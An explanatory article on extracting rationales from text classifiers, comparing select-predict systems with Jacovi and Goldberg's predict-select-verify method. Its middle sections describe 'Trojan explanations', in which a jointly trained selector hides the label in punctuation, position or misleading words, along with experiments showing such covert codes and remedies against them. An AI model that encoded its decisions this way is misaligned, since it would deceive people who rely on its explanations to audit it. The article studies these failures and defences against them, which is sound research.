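# Predict-select-verify: extracting the sentences behind a classifier's prediction and testing whether they are sufficient

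## Rationales, selectors and predictors

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Modern classifiers are large neural networks, and a person can't tell from reading their weights why a text received its label. One common remedy is to have the system mark a few words or sentences as the evidence for its answer. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) proposed a way to produce and check such marks, which they named predict-select-verify. The classifier labels the full text, a second component selects part of it, and the classifier runs again on that part alone to see whether the label stays the same.

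The claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor" comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a fact-checking collection built from Wikipedia. Suppose a classifier takes this claim and the Wikipedia page on Kumar, outputs "supported", and marks one sentence of the page: "In 2000, he starred in the Priyadarshan-directed comedy Hera Pheri." What can a reader conclude from the mark?

The classifier may have based its answer on that sentence alone. It may have used the whole page, even though the sentence would have been enough by itself. Or the sentence may just be what a person would have pointed to, and the classifier reached "supported" another way, for instance because most claims of the form "X is an actor" in its training data were true. The marked page looks the same in all three cases. Knowing that the sentence is a sensible choice doesn't help much, because there are many sensible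 choices. When Thorne and colleagues had an expert annotator search Wikipedia for everything that supports the Kumar claim, the annotator found 34 sentences, most of them film listings.

### The parts and their names

The marked part of the text is called the *rationale*. The word first referred to text marked by people. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators who were sorting film reviews to highlight the phrases that justified each label, so that a classifier could learn from fewer examples. Later researchers applied the word to text that a system selects. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer "highlight" because "rationalization" suggests a human intention that the machine may not have, but both "highlight" and "rationale" are in use.

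A *gold rationale* is the evidence that human annotators mark as supporting the correct label. It records why people think that label is right. A system's rationale should reveal something about the system, even when its predicted label is wrong.

The *predictor* is the model that assigns the label. The *selector* chooses the rationale, and may be a second neural network or a search procedure. The input is a sequence of n words, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and the rationale is a binary mask over it, h = (h₁, …, hₙ), with hᵢ = 1 if word i belongs to the rationale and 0 if not. For the text "the romance was enchanting", the mask (0, 1, 0, 1) selects "romance" and "enchanting". If the selector works with whole sentences, all the words in a sentence have the same mask value.

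Applying the mask to the text gives the *reduced input* h ⊙ x, which the predictor receives when it runs on the rationale alone. The notation does not specify whether the unselected words are deleted, replaced with a placeholder, or replaced with other text. A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible masks, so a selector has more than a million to choose from when the text is twenty words long.

### Selecting first, then predicting

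The established design when Jacovi and Goldberg wrote was *select-predict*. The selector mₛ takes the full text and outputs a mask, and the predictor mₚ receives only the words that the mask lets through:

m(x) = mₚ(mₛ(x) ⊙ x)

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the version that most later work starts from. Its data were beer reviews with the reviewers' star ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. If a reviewer gave five stars for appearance, the system should predict that rating and select a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The selector (the paper's "generator") is a recurrent network that processes the review in both directions and gives each word a probability of selection. The predictor (the paper's "encoder") is another recurrent network that predicts the ratings from the selected words.

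Nobody shows the selector a correct rationale during training. It learns from a cost, which in the notation above reads

cost = ‖mₚ(h ⊙ x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ hₜ + λ₂ Σ |hₜ − hₜ₋₁|

where y is the reviewer's actual rating. The first term is the error of the prediction made from the rationale. The second charges for every selected word, so rationales stay short. The third charges for every switch between selected and unselected words, so the selection tends to form phrases. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much brevity and continuity matter compared with accuracy.

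Ideally, training would minimise the expected loss over all masks the selector might produce, but there are far too many to add up. Lei and colleagues therefore draw a few masks at random from the selector's own probabilities, compute the loss for each, and adjust the selector so that masks with a high loss become less likely relative to those with a low loss. This is a form of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The predictor trains on the same sampled masks, so the two networks adapt to each other. Lei and colleagues describe a rationale as text that gets nearly the same prediction as the full input would, but their loss compares the prediction on the rationale with the reviewer's rating and doesn't use a prediction on the full text.

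For about 1,000 of the reviews, people had labeled each sentence with the aspect it describes. Of the words the system selected for appearance, 96 percent were in sentences about appearance. The figure was 95 percent for smell and 80 percent for palate. A comparison model that selected words by attention weight (the weight a network gives each word when it combines them) reached 81, 88 and 65 percent. These percentages measure how often the selected words were on the right topic, as judged by human annotators.

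Because training by sampling is unstable, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) introduced FRESH, a simpler system that has separately trained parts and works in three steps.

1. A support model trains on full texts in the ordinary way. Its only job is to supply an importance score for each word, taken from its attention weights or from gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to a word's representation would move the output.
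2. An extractor turns the scores into a mask. It keeps either the k highest-scoring words or the unbroken stretch of k words with the highest total score.
3. A new classifier trains from scratch on the extracted text and never receives anything else, in training or in use.

The importance scores need not accurately reflect how the support model works, because the support model does not make the final prediction. On film reviews, the best version of FRESH had a macro F1 of 0.94 using 30 percent of each review, against 0.95 for a classifier given the full text. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results over labels; a perfect score is 1. On single sentences of about 17 words, FRESH kept a fifth of the words and scored 0.81, against 0.90 with the full text. Over five training runs on these sentences that differed only in their random seed, FRESH scored between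 0.80 and 0.82, while the better version of the system of Lei and colleagues ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

Jain and colleagues call their rationales *faithful by construction*, and the same argument covers the earlier system. The predictor receives only the rationale, so no other text can influence its step. This holds however complicated the predictor is, and needs no experiment to confirm it. But the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector receives the whole text, and Jain and colleagues grant that their method cannot readily explain why it chose one rationale over another, or how the classifier uses the words it gets. A selector can in effect determine the answer before the predictor runs, and the guarantee would still hold.

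### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the prediction, and *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflated the two, which is easy to do because a convincing rationale feels accurate.

A rationale can be plausible without being faithful. If a developer trains a separate program on thousands of gold rationales and attaches it to the fact-checker, the program will mark the Hera Pheri sentence, or one just as good. People will find that choice convincing, but the program would mark the same sentence regardless of how the fact-checker used the page.

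Conversely, rationales can be faithful by construction yet unacceptable to any fact-checker. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) trained the system of Lei and colleagues on FEVER without gold rationales. The system reached a macro F1 of 0.718 on the labels, but the overlap between its rationales and the gold ones was 0.000. Selecting the whole page would have produced some overlap, so the system must have selected words elsewhere or almost none. Jain and colleagues found that such systems do tend to collapse into selecting everything or nothing.

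Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject gold labels, because these reflect what people think the model ought to do. The argument seems right to me for ratings and gold rationales, though it leaves open what to measure instead.

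Jain and colleagues used human annotators to measure plausibility, giving them only the rationales for 100 test items per task and asking for the label. On film reviews, annotators were right 92 percent of the time with unbroken FRESH rationales and 99 percent with gold ones. They were also right 84 percent of the time with random stretches of the same length, which makes the FRESH result less impressive. On a harder reading task, the figures were 69 percent for FRESH, 65 for random stretches and 87 for gold. Predict-select-verify tests only whether a rationale is enough for the predictor, which is a separate question from whether it is enough for a person.

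Faithfulness still has no settled measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls it an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the proxies researchers use instead can disagree across tasks and models.

### Three datasets with gold rationales

ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in a common format, each with gold rationales. Three of these datasets recur in the experiments on sufficiency, and the table gives their sizes in the ERASER version.

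| Dataset | The predictor decides whether | Gold rationale | Training / validation / test items | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | a document supports or refutes a claim | sentences | 97,957 / 6,122 / 6,111 | 327 |
| MultiRC | an answer to a question is true or false | sentences | 24,029 / 3,214 / 4,848 | 303 |
| Movies | a review is positive or negative | words and phrases | 1,600 / 200 / 200 | 774 |

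The original FEVER has 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences and often altered. Other annotators then labelled each claim and chose the evidence. Their guidelines set a sufficiency test for humans, which was whether the selected sentences alone would give them strong reason to believe the claim true or false. They found this test hard to apply. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 items, most of the annotation errors had the right label but too little evidence. For example, "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships. ERASER drops the claims that Wikipedia could not settle and those whose evidence spans several documents.

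In *Looking Beyond the Surface*, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) introduced MultiRC, a set of about 6,000 questions on short passages, designed so that no single sentence answers a question. To check this, they showed workers each question with one of its evidence sentences at a time, and discarded the question if a majority thought any one sentence was enough. One of the remaining questions is what children learn from games and sports. Half of the answer, to follow rules and work together, is in one sentence and half is in the next.

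Zaidan and colleagues annotated the Movies collection, which contains 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. Annotators highlighted phrases that indicate whether someone should see the film or avoid it, about eight or nine per review. They were told not to search for every such phrase, so the original gold rationales omit plenty of usable evidence. DeYoung and colleagues later collected fuller annotations for the test reviews.

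### What people use a rationale for

Jacovi and Goldberg list three uses for rationales. The first is to *dispute* a decision. A person can object that the system wrongly ignored words outside the rationale, or that words inside it should have led to a different answer. The second is to *debug* the model. If the fact-checker gets a claim wrong, its developer wants to know whether it marked the wrong sentence or drew the wrong label from the right one, because the repairs differ. The third is to take *advice*. A user who does not know the right answer can use the rationale to decide how far to trust the system, and may well trust it less if the marks fall on commas and words like "the".

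Some of these uses depend on faithfulness more than others, and disputes depend on it heavily. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending and believes its explanation shows how it reached the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge and the defendant will argue over evidence that played no part in the prediction.

The standard for useful advice is much lower. In another example, an imaginary system marks random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Users who trust the answers with marked content words will make better decisions, although the marks show nothing about how the system reached any answer.

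## How selecting before predicting can hide the decision

Developers usually train the selector and predictor of a select-predict system together, with the single aim of getting the final label right. Because the selector reads the whole text, it can meet that aim by predicting the label itself and then passing on whatever words will lead the predictor to the same label. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as a hidden "predict-select-predict" chain. The rationale is still faithful by construction, but the selector has already made the decision, possibly based on other words.

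### Trojan explanations

Suppose the selector marks a few words near the start of a review when it classifies the review as positive, and a few near the end when it classifies it as negative. A predictor trained alongside it can learn to predict the label from position alone. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a *Trojan explanation*, meaning that the rationale carries information about the label in a form its reader would not expect. The selector could also encode the label by marking more words for one label than for the other, or by marking commas for one and full stops for the other. Even the absence of distinctive words can encode a label. If the selector passes sports words for sports stories, business words for business stories and nothing distinctive for science stories, the predictor can learn to output "science" when it receives no distinctive words.

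Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the rationales of real systems contain such signals by training a separate classifier to predict a system's decision from the mask alone, without the words. On AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics, the classifier was right 41.4 percent of the time when given masks from the system of Lei and colleagues, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

In a second test, the classifier received only the rationale's length and its counts of capital letters and of punctuation marks such as commas, full stops, dashes and brackets. Punctuation may differ between topics anyway, so this test compares the results with those from the same counts for the full text. For both tests, the table gives the percentage of decisions that the classifier predicted correctly. IMDB contains film reviews and Elec contains electronics reviews.

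| Dataset | Guessing | Mask alone, Lei and colleagues | Mask alone, FRESH | Counts, full text | Counts, Lei and colleagues | Counts, FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 43.3 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 52.5 |
| Elec | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 57.7 |

Jacovi and Goldberg note that the signal is available to the predictor and that nothing guarantees the predictor ignores it, but the tests do not prove that the predictor uses it. The FRESH results are another reason for caution. FRESH trains its predictor after the extractor has finished, so the two cannot have learned a code together, yet its masks also predict its decisions better than guessing. Some of the signal may have a harmless cause. If reviewers who dislike a film tend to put their verdict in the last line, a selector that selects only verdicts will mark the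 last line more often in negative reviews than in positive ones.

### The dominant selector

A selector can also steer the predictor with words that look like good evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The review is favourable, but in their example the system labels it negative and selects "disappointed" as the evidence.

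In their example, "Iran" was correlated with negative reviews in the training data more reliably than "disappointed" was, since people also write "not disappointed". The selector had learned to imitate human rationales, and human annotators avoid giving a country's name as the reason for a bad review. So the selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but gives the predictor only "disappointed", which an annotator might have marked. From that word, the predictor outputs "negative". If someone changes "Iran" to "Hawaii", the prediction switches to positive, although "disappointed", the supposed explanation, is still in the review.

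The predictor learns to rely on a weak clue such as "disappointed" because the selector passes the word on only after classifying the review as negative. Suppose 200 training reviews contain the word, of which 120 are negative and 80 are positive. In the full texts, it indicates a negative review 60 percent of the time. The selector correctly identifies 114 of the 120 negative reviews and wrongly classifies 4 of the 80 positive ones as negative, so the predictor receives the word 118 times. In 114 of those cases, or 97 percent, the review is negative, which makes the word an excellent clue for the predictor.

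The rationale points to the wrong fault. A developer would conclude that the system overreacts to "disappointed" and would not fix its response to "Iran". This happens without a secret code, because the predictor does respond to "disappointed".

Another of the paper's examples is a long, mixed review that calls a book holder sturdy and nice but a little expensive, and says its clamps tend to fall off. One imaginary system marks only the word "nice", while another marks enough of the review to summarise it. Both answer "positive". If a user of the first system claims that sturdiness played no part in the decision, nobody can check, because the selector read about the sturdiness and may have used it. The claim looks easier to check in the second system, but the user still has to assume that the selector only summarised the review and did not decide the answer.

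### Lower accuracy

Select-predict systems also tend to make more mistakes than classifiers that use the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg report this as a percentage increase in error. For the system of Lei and colleagues, the increase was 7 percent on one set of film-review sentences, 31 percent on MultiRC, 33 percent on AG News and 160 percent on Movies. For FRESH, it ranged from zero on MultiRC to 90 percent on another set of film-review sentences. When the full-text classifier is rarely wrong, a few extra errors produce a large percentage increase. For example, going from 5 errors in a hundred to 13 is an increase of 160 percent, and the fall in FRESH's score on Movies from 0.95 to 0.94 counts as an increase of 20 percent.

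Jacovi and Goldberg count this as a failure because people can point to the evidence for a decision without making worse decisions. They attribute it to the selector, which has to summarise the text and does so imperfectly.

In more recent results, the loss in accuracy seems to depend heavily on the task and the size of the model. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) trained selectors and predictors together from BERT, a pretrained language model, and limited the rationale to about a tenth of each IMDB review. Accuracy fell from 0.914 on the full text to 0.912 with the base version of BERT, and from 0.877 to 0.863 with the much smaller BERT Mini. On an image task with 20 classes, where the selector chose 15 percent of the patches, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.645. Dai and Goebel attribute the losses to a circular dependence in training, in which the selector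 needs a good predictor to learn which features matter, and the predictor needs good selections to learn the task.

Dai and Goebel argue that accuracy at a fixed rationale length is a more objective measure of a rationale than agreement with human annotators. If a system bases a cancer diagnosis on the name of the hospital, a rationale that marks the hospital's name is a good one, even if a doctor would not have marked it. But a selector that encodes the label in its selection will also score well on accuracy, and Dai and Goebel acknowledge that the design "remains vulnerable" to this kind of covert communication.

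### Codes in jointly trained systems

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, show with a simple example how a selector and predictor can reach perfect accuracy with a worthless rationale. The task is to tell photographs of boats from photographs of islands. Sea and sky are equally common in both classes, so neither indicates the class in the original data. But if the selector passes a patch of sea from every boat picture and a patch of sky from every island picture, the predictor can classify every picture correctly. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, found it unclear what form of interpretability, if any, such systems offer.

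Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) report a textual counterpart in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. In beer reviews, a trained selector passed a single full stop as its rationale for a positive review, an example they describe as cherry-picked. They argue that this can happen even when the data contain no misleading pattern. A full stop T may be unrelated to the label Y in the reviews, so that P(Y | T) = P(Y), but the predictor learns from what a particular selector g passes on, and P(Y | T, g) can be very different from P(Y).

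One experiment tested how readily a predictor learns meaningless patterns by training it on a random tenth of each review. It reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58 percent from the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which means that much of its success was memorisation. Still, a selector that learns from such a predictor's training scores will be rewarded for selecting noise.

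The most telling experiment on text that I know of is in a master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025). It used FEVER, where the input is a claim followed by a Wikipedia page. The task should be impossible without the claim, and a classifier trained on the pages alone got only 56 percent of the test items right. Holvoet then trained a selector and predictor together and penalised the selector for every word of the claim that it passed on. In the best runs it passed on none of them, but the predictor was still right on 80 percent of the test items with a tenth of the input and 78 percent with a fifth. On the validation items, its accuracy was 82 percent at both lengths, while a separate predictor trained on full texts got 49 percent right with the same rationales.

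The separate predictor had never trained on fragments, which may account for part of the gap. But the page-only classifier had trained on complete pages without claims and still did little better than guessing, so the jointly trained predictor must have received information about the claim or the answer through the selector. For the claim "Wish Upon did not star Ryan Phillipe", the selector passed "upon", "thriller", "ryan", "phillipe", "sydney" and "2017" from the page, and the predictor correctly answered that the page refutes the claim. These words hint at what the claim is about but don't include its "not", on which the answer depends. Holvoet looked in the rationales for the code that carried this information and could not find it.

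Even without the penalty, some systems predicted accurately while passing on very little of the claim. Across 14 ordinary training runs, the selector passed on between 2 and 94 percent of the claim, and some runs at 2 to 4 percent still reached 75 to 77 percent accuracy on the test items. Runs with the same rationale length differed only in their random seed, so a developer training a system cannot tell in advance how much of the claim its selector will pass on. The effect was much weaker on MultiRC, where Holvoet penalised the selector for passing on the question and answer. The joint system reached 58 and 60 percent on the validation items, against 55 and 52 for the separate predictor.

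Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) proved in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that the training objective need not prevent the extractor from hiding the decision in its selection. They studied classifiers for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, with the same design. An extractor picks part of the graph, and a classifier labels the graph from that part. Suppose every graph contains the same few nodes, one for each label. The extractor can work out the correct label and output the matching node, and the classifier can translate the node back into the label. They showed that this solution achieves the lowest possible error for five published systems. In their toy example, the task is to say whether red or blue nodes are in the majority, and the rationale is always a single green or violet node, which has no bearing on which colour is in the majority.

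They then trained systems on sentences from film reviews. Each sentence was represented as a graph and contained a comma and a full stop. One system, which had to select a tenth of each sentence, selected punctuation and words like "the" and had an accuracy of 82.5 percent. Another selected emotional words and reached 83.0 percent. A third selected the whole sentence and reached 84.0 percent. A developer who compared only the accuracies would see little difference between the three systems.

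A deliberate code can improve accuracy. When Azzolin and colleagues trained one system to mark particular background pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, its accuracy rose from an average of 42 percent, with wide variation between runs, to 95 percent. They also found that common tests of faithfulness can miss such rationales.

### Remedies that keep the order

Several groups have tried to make codes harder to learn while still selecting before predicting. Wäldchen and colleagues use two selectors, a helpful one called "Merlin" and a hostile one called "Morgana". The predictor, "Arthur", does not know which of them sent the features, and may answer "don't know". If Arthur takes sea to mean "boat" and sky to mean "island", Morgana can send the sky from a boat picture and Arthur will wrongly answer "island". Arthur does better to answer "don't know" to both, and Merlin then has to send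 something that appears in only one class, such as part of the boat.

This setup gives a mathematical guarantee. The *precision* of a feature is the probability that another picture containing it belongs to the same class. If Merlin's features have average precision p, the information they carry about the class is, on average, at least

H(class) − H_b(p), where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

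H(class) is the uncertainty about the class before anyone sees a feature, which is one bit for two equally common classes. Sea and sky have a precision of 0.5, so the bound is zero. At a precision of 0.95, the bound is about 0.71 bits.

Developers usually cannot measure precision directly, so Wäldchen and colleagues bound it using how often Arthur fails with Merlin's features and how often Morgana fools him, both of which can be measured on test data. Low error rates do not always guarantee high precision. In one of their examples, the first class has six pictures with a different fish in each and one picture with six fruits, and the second class has six pictures with a different fruit in each and one picture with all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This fails on only 2 of the 14 pictures, but each fish and each fruit appears exactly once in each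 class and so has a precision of 0.5. The general bound therefore includes a correction for this kind of imbalance, but the correction is hard to calculate for complex data. The theory covers two classes, and the experiments used two small datasets. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the approach to inputs encoded as concepts and restates the original guarantees for two classes.

Liu, Niu and colleagues train the predictor against an attacker, a second selector that looks for text in each review that will make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pass it a full stop from a negative review. The predictor is then trained to give both labels equal probability on whatever the attacker sends, which breaks the link between the full stop and the label.

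An attacker might also find real praise in a negative review, which would train the predictor to give real evidence less weight. Liu and colleagues show that the damage is limited, because at worst the predictor receives a phrase of praise from the attacker as often as from the ordinary selector. Its target is then 1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, so its output settles at 0.75, which still counts as positive. After this training, the attacker succeeded only about half the time, roughly what guessing would give. With rationales of about a tenth of the text, agreement with human rationales, measured by F1, rose from 48.8 to 57.8 on the appearance of beers and from 33.5 to 47.1 on hotel service.

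Another remedy addresses the way the two parts narrow each other's choices. Also in 2025, Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, split the usual training loss for a rationale Z into two parts:

loss = H(Y | Z) + D_KL(P(Y | Z) ‖ P(Ŷ | Z))

The first term is the uncertainty about the true label Y that remains once the rationale is known. The second measures how far the predictor's output Ŷ is from the best prediction possible from that rationale. A poor rationale that the predictor has learned to use well can therefore score better than a good one that it has rarely received. In the experiments, the selector soon settled on nearly the same words at every step, and the predictor was sometimes less accurate on human rationales than on the selector's.

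Training the predictor on random selections first did not help, because over 80 percent of the words in a typical review were irrelevant. A smaller disturbance worked, which was to drop each selected word with a probability of 0.3 during training and replace the dropped words with random unselected ones. For beer palate, F1 against human rationales rose from 51.2 to 59.9 and accuracy from 75.0 to 83.9 percent. The gains were smaller on hotel reviews, where accuracy was already around 97 percent. Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, so these results do not establish how much hidden coding the disturbance removes.

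Holvoet's remedy targets the coding more directly. A separate predictor, trained on full texts and then frozen, receives the same rationale, and a penalty applies when the two predictors' outputs differ. The average gap in accuracy between them fell from 0.21 to 0.08 when the selector kept a tenth of the input, and from 0.11 to 0.03 when it kept a fifth. Some fall was expected because the penalty targets almost the same gap that the score measures. A more informative result is that the selectors now passed on between 60 and 98 percent of the claim, when some had earlier passed on almost none. Accuracy stayed about the same.

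Dai and Goebel trained a small system on the rationales and predictions of a larger one. This raised BERT Mini's score on IMDB from 0.863 to 0.892, above its score on full texts, and the smallest image model's score from 0.645 to 0.777. They suggest that imitation gives the small system less freedom to develop its own code. But the small system can also copy the larger one's code, so the benefit depends on someone having checked the larger system.

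A single model can also select and predict at the same time, as in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025). It reads the full text and outputs the label together with a mask for each possible label, so no selector limits the text used to choose the label. Predict-select-verify likewise takes the label from the full text.

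## The predict-select-verify chain and what it guarantees

Predict-select-verify has three steps.

1. The predictor mₚ receives the full text x and outputs a label, ŷ = mₚ(x). This label is the system's answer, and no later step can change it.
2. The selector mₛ proposes a rationale h.
3. The predictor receives the reduced input h ⊙ x. The system accepts h only if mₚ(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

Jacovi and Goldberg write the last two steps as one, in which the selector must return a rationale that satisfies the equation. In practice, a selector will often have to test several candidates. Some rationale always passes, because selecting every word gives back the full text. The full text is useless as an explanation, so the system needs a length limit or a preference for short rationales. Under a strict limit, the system may find no rationale that passes, and it then has to give its label without one.

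The check uses the predicted label, which may be wrong. If a fact-checker outputs "refuted" for a true claim, an accepted rationale is a passage that leads it to "refuted", and a developer looking for the error will want to see that passage. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, changed an existing extraction method to use the predicted label. Their classifier predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a case. The original method looked for text that supported the correct label, which is not available when a classifier is in use.

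### A worked example

Suppose a predictor has to decide whether a page supports or refutes the claim "The Fenwell Bridge opened before 1950". The bridge and the page are invented. The page has five sentences, and each adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of "supported". Log-odds are another way of writing a probability p:

z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The predictor outputs "supported" when z is above 0, or equivalently when p is above 0.5. Its bias is −0.5, so with no sentences it leans slightly towards "refuted". The last three columns of the table give its output when it receives only one sentence.

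| | Sentence | Adds | z alone | p alone | Label alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Fenwell Bridge crosses the river south of the town. | 0 | −0.5 | 0.378 | refuted |
| 2 | The first cars drove over it in the summer of 1936. | +2.0 | 1.5 | 0.818 | supported |
| 3 | A postcard from 1941 shows a bus on the bridge. | +1.5 | 1.0 | 0.731 | supported |
| 4 | The present deck dates from 1962. | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0.168 | refuted |
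| 5 | Before the bridge, people crossed by ferry. | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.426 | refuted |

On the full page, the total is −0.5 + 0 + 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.1 + 0.2 = 2.1, which gives p = 0.891, so the predictor's final answer is "supported".

Now the selector selects sentence 4. The predictor runs on that sentence alone and outputs "refuted" (p = 0.168). This differs from the original label, "supported", so the system rejects the sentence. The selector then selects sentence 2, the predictor outputs "supported" (p = 0.818), and the system accepts it. The user sees the label "supported" with sentence 2 marked.

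In a real network, the effect of a sentence usually depends on the sentences around it, so no single number can describe its contribution. Leaving a sentence out can also have side effects on a real predictor, whereas a missing sentence in this example adds exactly zero.

### A predictor that can handle fragments

The third step gives a single sentence to a predictor that may have been trained only on whole pages. Its output could then depend on how much the input differs from its training data, and the check could reject a good rationale or accept a poor one. The predictor therefore has to work on both full and partial texts.

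Jacovi and Goldberg chose BERT for this reason. In its initial training, BERT learns to recover words hidden from a text, so it has already processed a lot of incomplete input. They then trained it further on the task itself (fine-tuning), adding inputs with randomly chosen highlights to the ordinary full texts.

Using random highlights matters because their positions do not depend on the label. The predictor therefore cannot infer the label from those positions, as it could with a jointly trained selector.

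But random highlights often leave out whatever made the label right. If the Fenwell page is in the training data and the random highlight keeps only sentence 1, the predictor learns to output "supported" from a remark about where the bridge is. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) object in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that random masking doesn't settle which words to hide or how many, and that hiding critical words may make the model worse. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on random highlights of beer reviews. It was right 65.7 percent of the time with a tenth of each review and 72.3 percent with a fifth, while a classifier with the full text reached 87.6 percent.

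*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* instead trains the classifying part of its single model on unaltered texts. It also passes rationales back through the model during training, but uses the result only to improve the rationales, so that they explain the classifier's decisions without shaping them. The classifier therefore gets no practice with the inputs it would see in a re-run. Jacovi and Goldberg's choice looks better for a design that depends on the re-run, because if the predictor can't handle fragments, passing or failing the check is weak evidence about whether the rationale is sufficient.

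Random highlights may not be enough, though, to keep the masked inputs similar to those the model was trained on. Jacovi published code for the method, *aligned highlights*, with the advice that anyone who wants real interpretations should take further steps to ensure this similarity.

### Eight claims about a marked passage

People readily see intentions in behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, in which viewers attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. Likewise, a user who sees a marked sentence will make an assumption about how it came to be marked, and that assumption may be wrong even if the explanation is faithful in the usual sense. Jacovi and Goldberg compare this to networks built from named modules. A diagram of the modules shows the computation accurately, but it misleads people if a module doesn't do what its name suggests.

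Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation *human-aligned* if the system behaves the way people will assume it does. Developers can choose the order of a system's steps but not how people interpret a marked sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that developers should start from what people are likely to assume and build the steps to fit it.

They list eight claims that someone could make about marked text. The table adds how each one fares under predict-select-verify.

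| Claim about the marked text | Belongs to | Under predict-select-verify |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the decision. | evidence | holds, for the selection as a whole |
| The system selected it after deciding. | evidence | holds |
| It is sufficient for the decision. | evidence and summary | holds, for this predictor |
| The system selected it without regard to the decision. | summary | false by design |
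| The system selected it before deciding. | summary | false by design |
| It includes all the information behind the decision. | summary | not secured |
| The pattern of marks is enough for the predictor to decide. | neither | false of the original label, which comes from the full text |
| It explains nothing. | neither | a trivial rationale can still pass |

Readers could reasonably make any of the first six claims, but they are unlikely to think of the last two, which describe how select-predict systems go wrong.

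The middle column distinguishes two uses of a marked passage. A *summary* is made before a decision, as when a clerk condenses a long case file for a judge who will rule from the condensed version. The clerk should not have a verdict in mind and must keep everything the ruling might need. If the judge instead reads the whole file, rules, and then quotes a passage to support the ruling, that passage is *evidence* for a decision already made. It has to support the ruling, but the judge was free to consider the rest of the file and may have done so.

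Select-predict looks like the clerk's arrangement, because a selector that works as intended chooses the passage before any decision exists. The passage therefore can't be described as chosen to support a decision. If the selector has already made a hidden decision, the passage isn't an impartial summary either. Developers can't rule this out, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue that select-predict guarantees none of the six reasonable claims, particularly when both parts train on the final task. A selector with no access to the task could in principle produce a true summary, but they knew of no such system in 2020. They also doubt that a summary suits every task. In natural language inference, for instance, the system has to determine whether one sentence follows from another, and there may be nothing to condense.

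### What an accepted rationale establishes

The chain aims only to find the judge's kind of passage, one selected after the decision and sufficient to support it. The system selects the rationale after it predicts, and the re-run shows whether the rationale is sufficient. On the Fenwell page, the predictor received sentence 2 alone and output "supported", which shows directly that sentence 2 is enough for that prediction.

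"Sufficient" here means sufficient for this predictor, and human experts may disagree. Namazov and colleagues tested two extraction methods by re-running their court classifier on the extracted text, and both scored well. They also had one legal expert mark the relevant facts in ten cases in which the court had found a violation. A second expert then judged whether each set of passages, from the two methods and from the first expert, supported a violation and was sufficient to conclude that there was one, the same two properties tested with the classifier. Namazov and colleagues report that the classifier's "reasons" for predicting violations differed substantially from the experts'. The study is small, with ten cases and one judging expert, but a few cases are enough to show that text sufficient for the classifier can be insufficient for an expert.

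Support is guaranteed only for the selection as a whole, so individual sentences in it may count against the predicted label. Suppose the selector proposes sentences 2 and 4 together. The total is −0.5 + 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.4, so p = 0.599 and the pair passes, although sentence 4 counts against the claim. The guarantee is weaker if the predictor favours a label by default. The Fenwell predictor has a bias of −0.5, so it outputs "refuted" even for an empty page. If it labels another page "refuted", a sentence that adds nothing, such as the one about the river, would pass as support.

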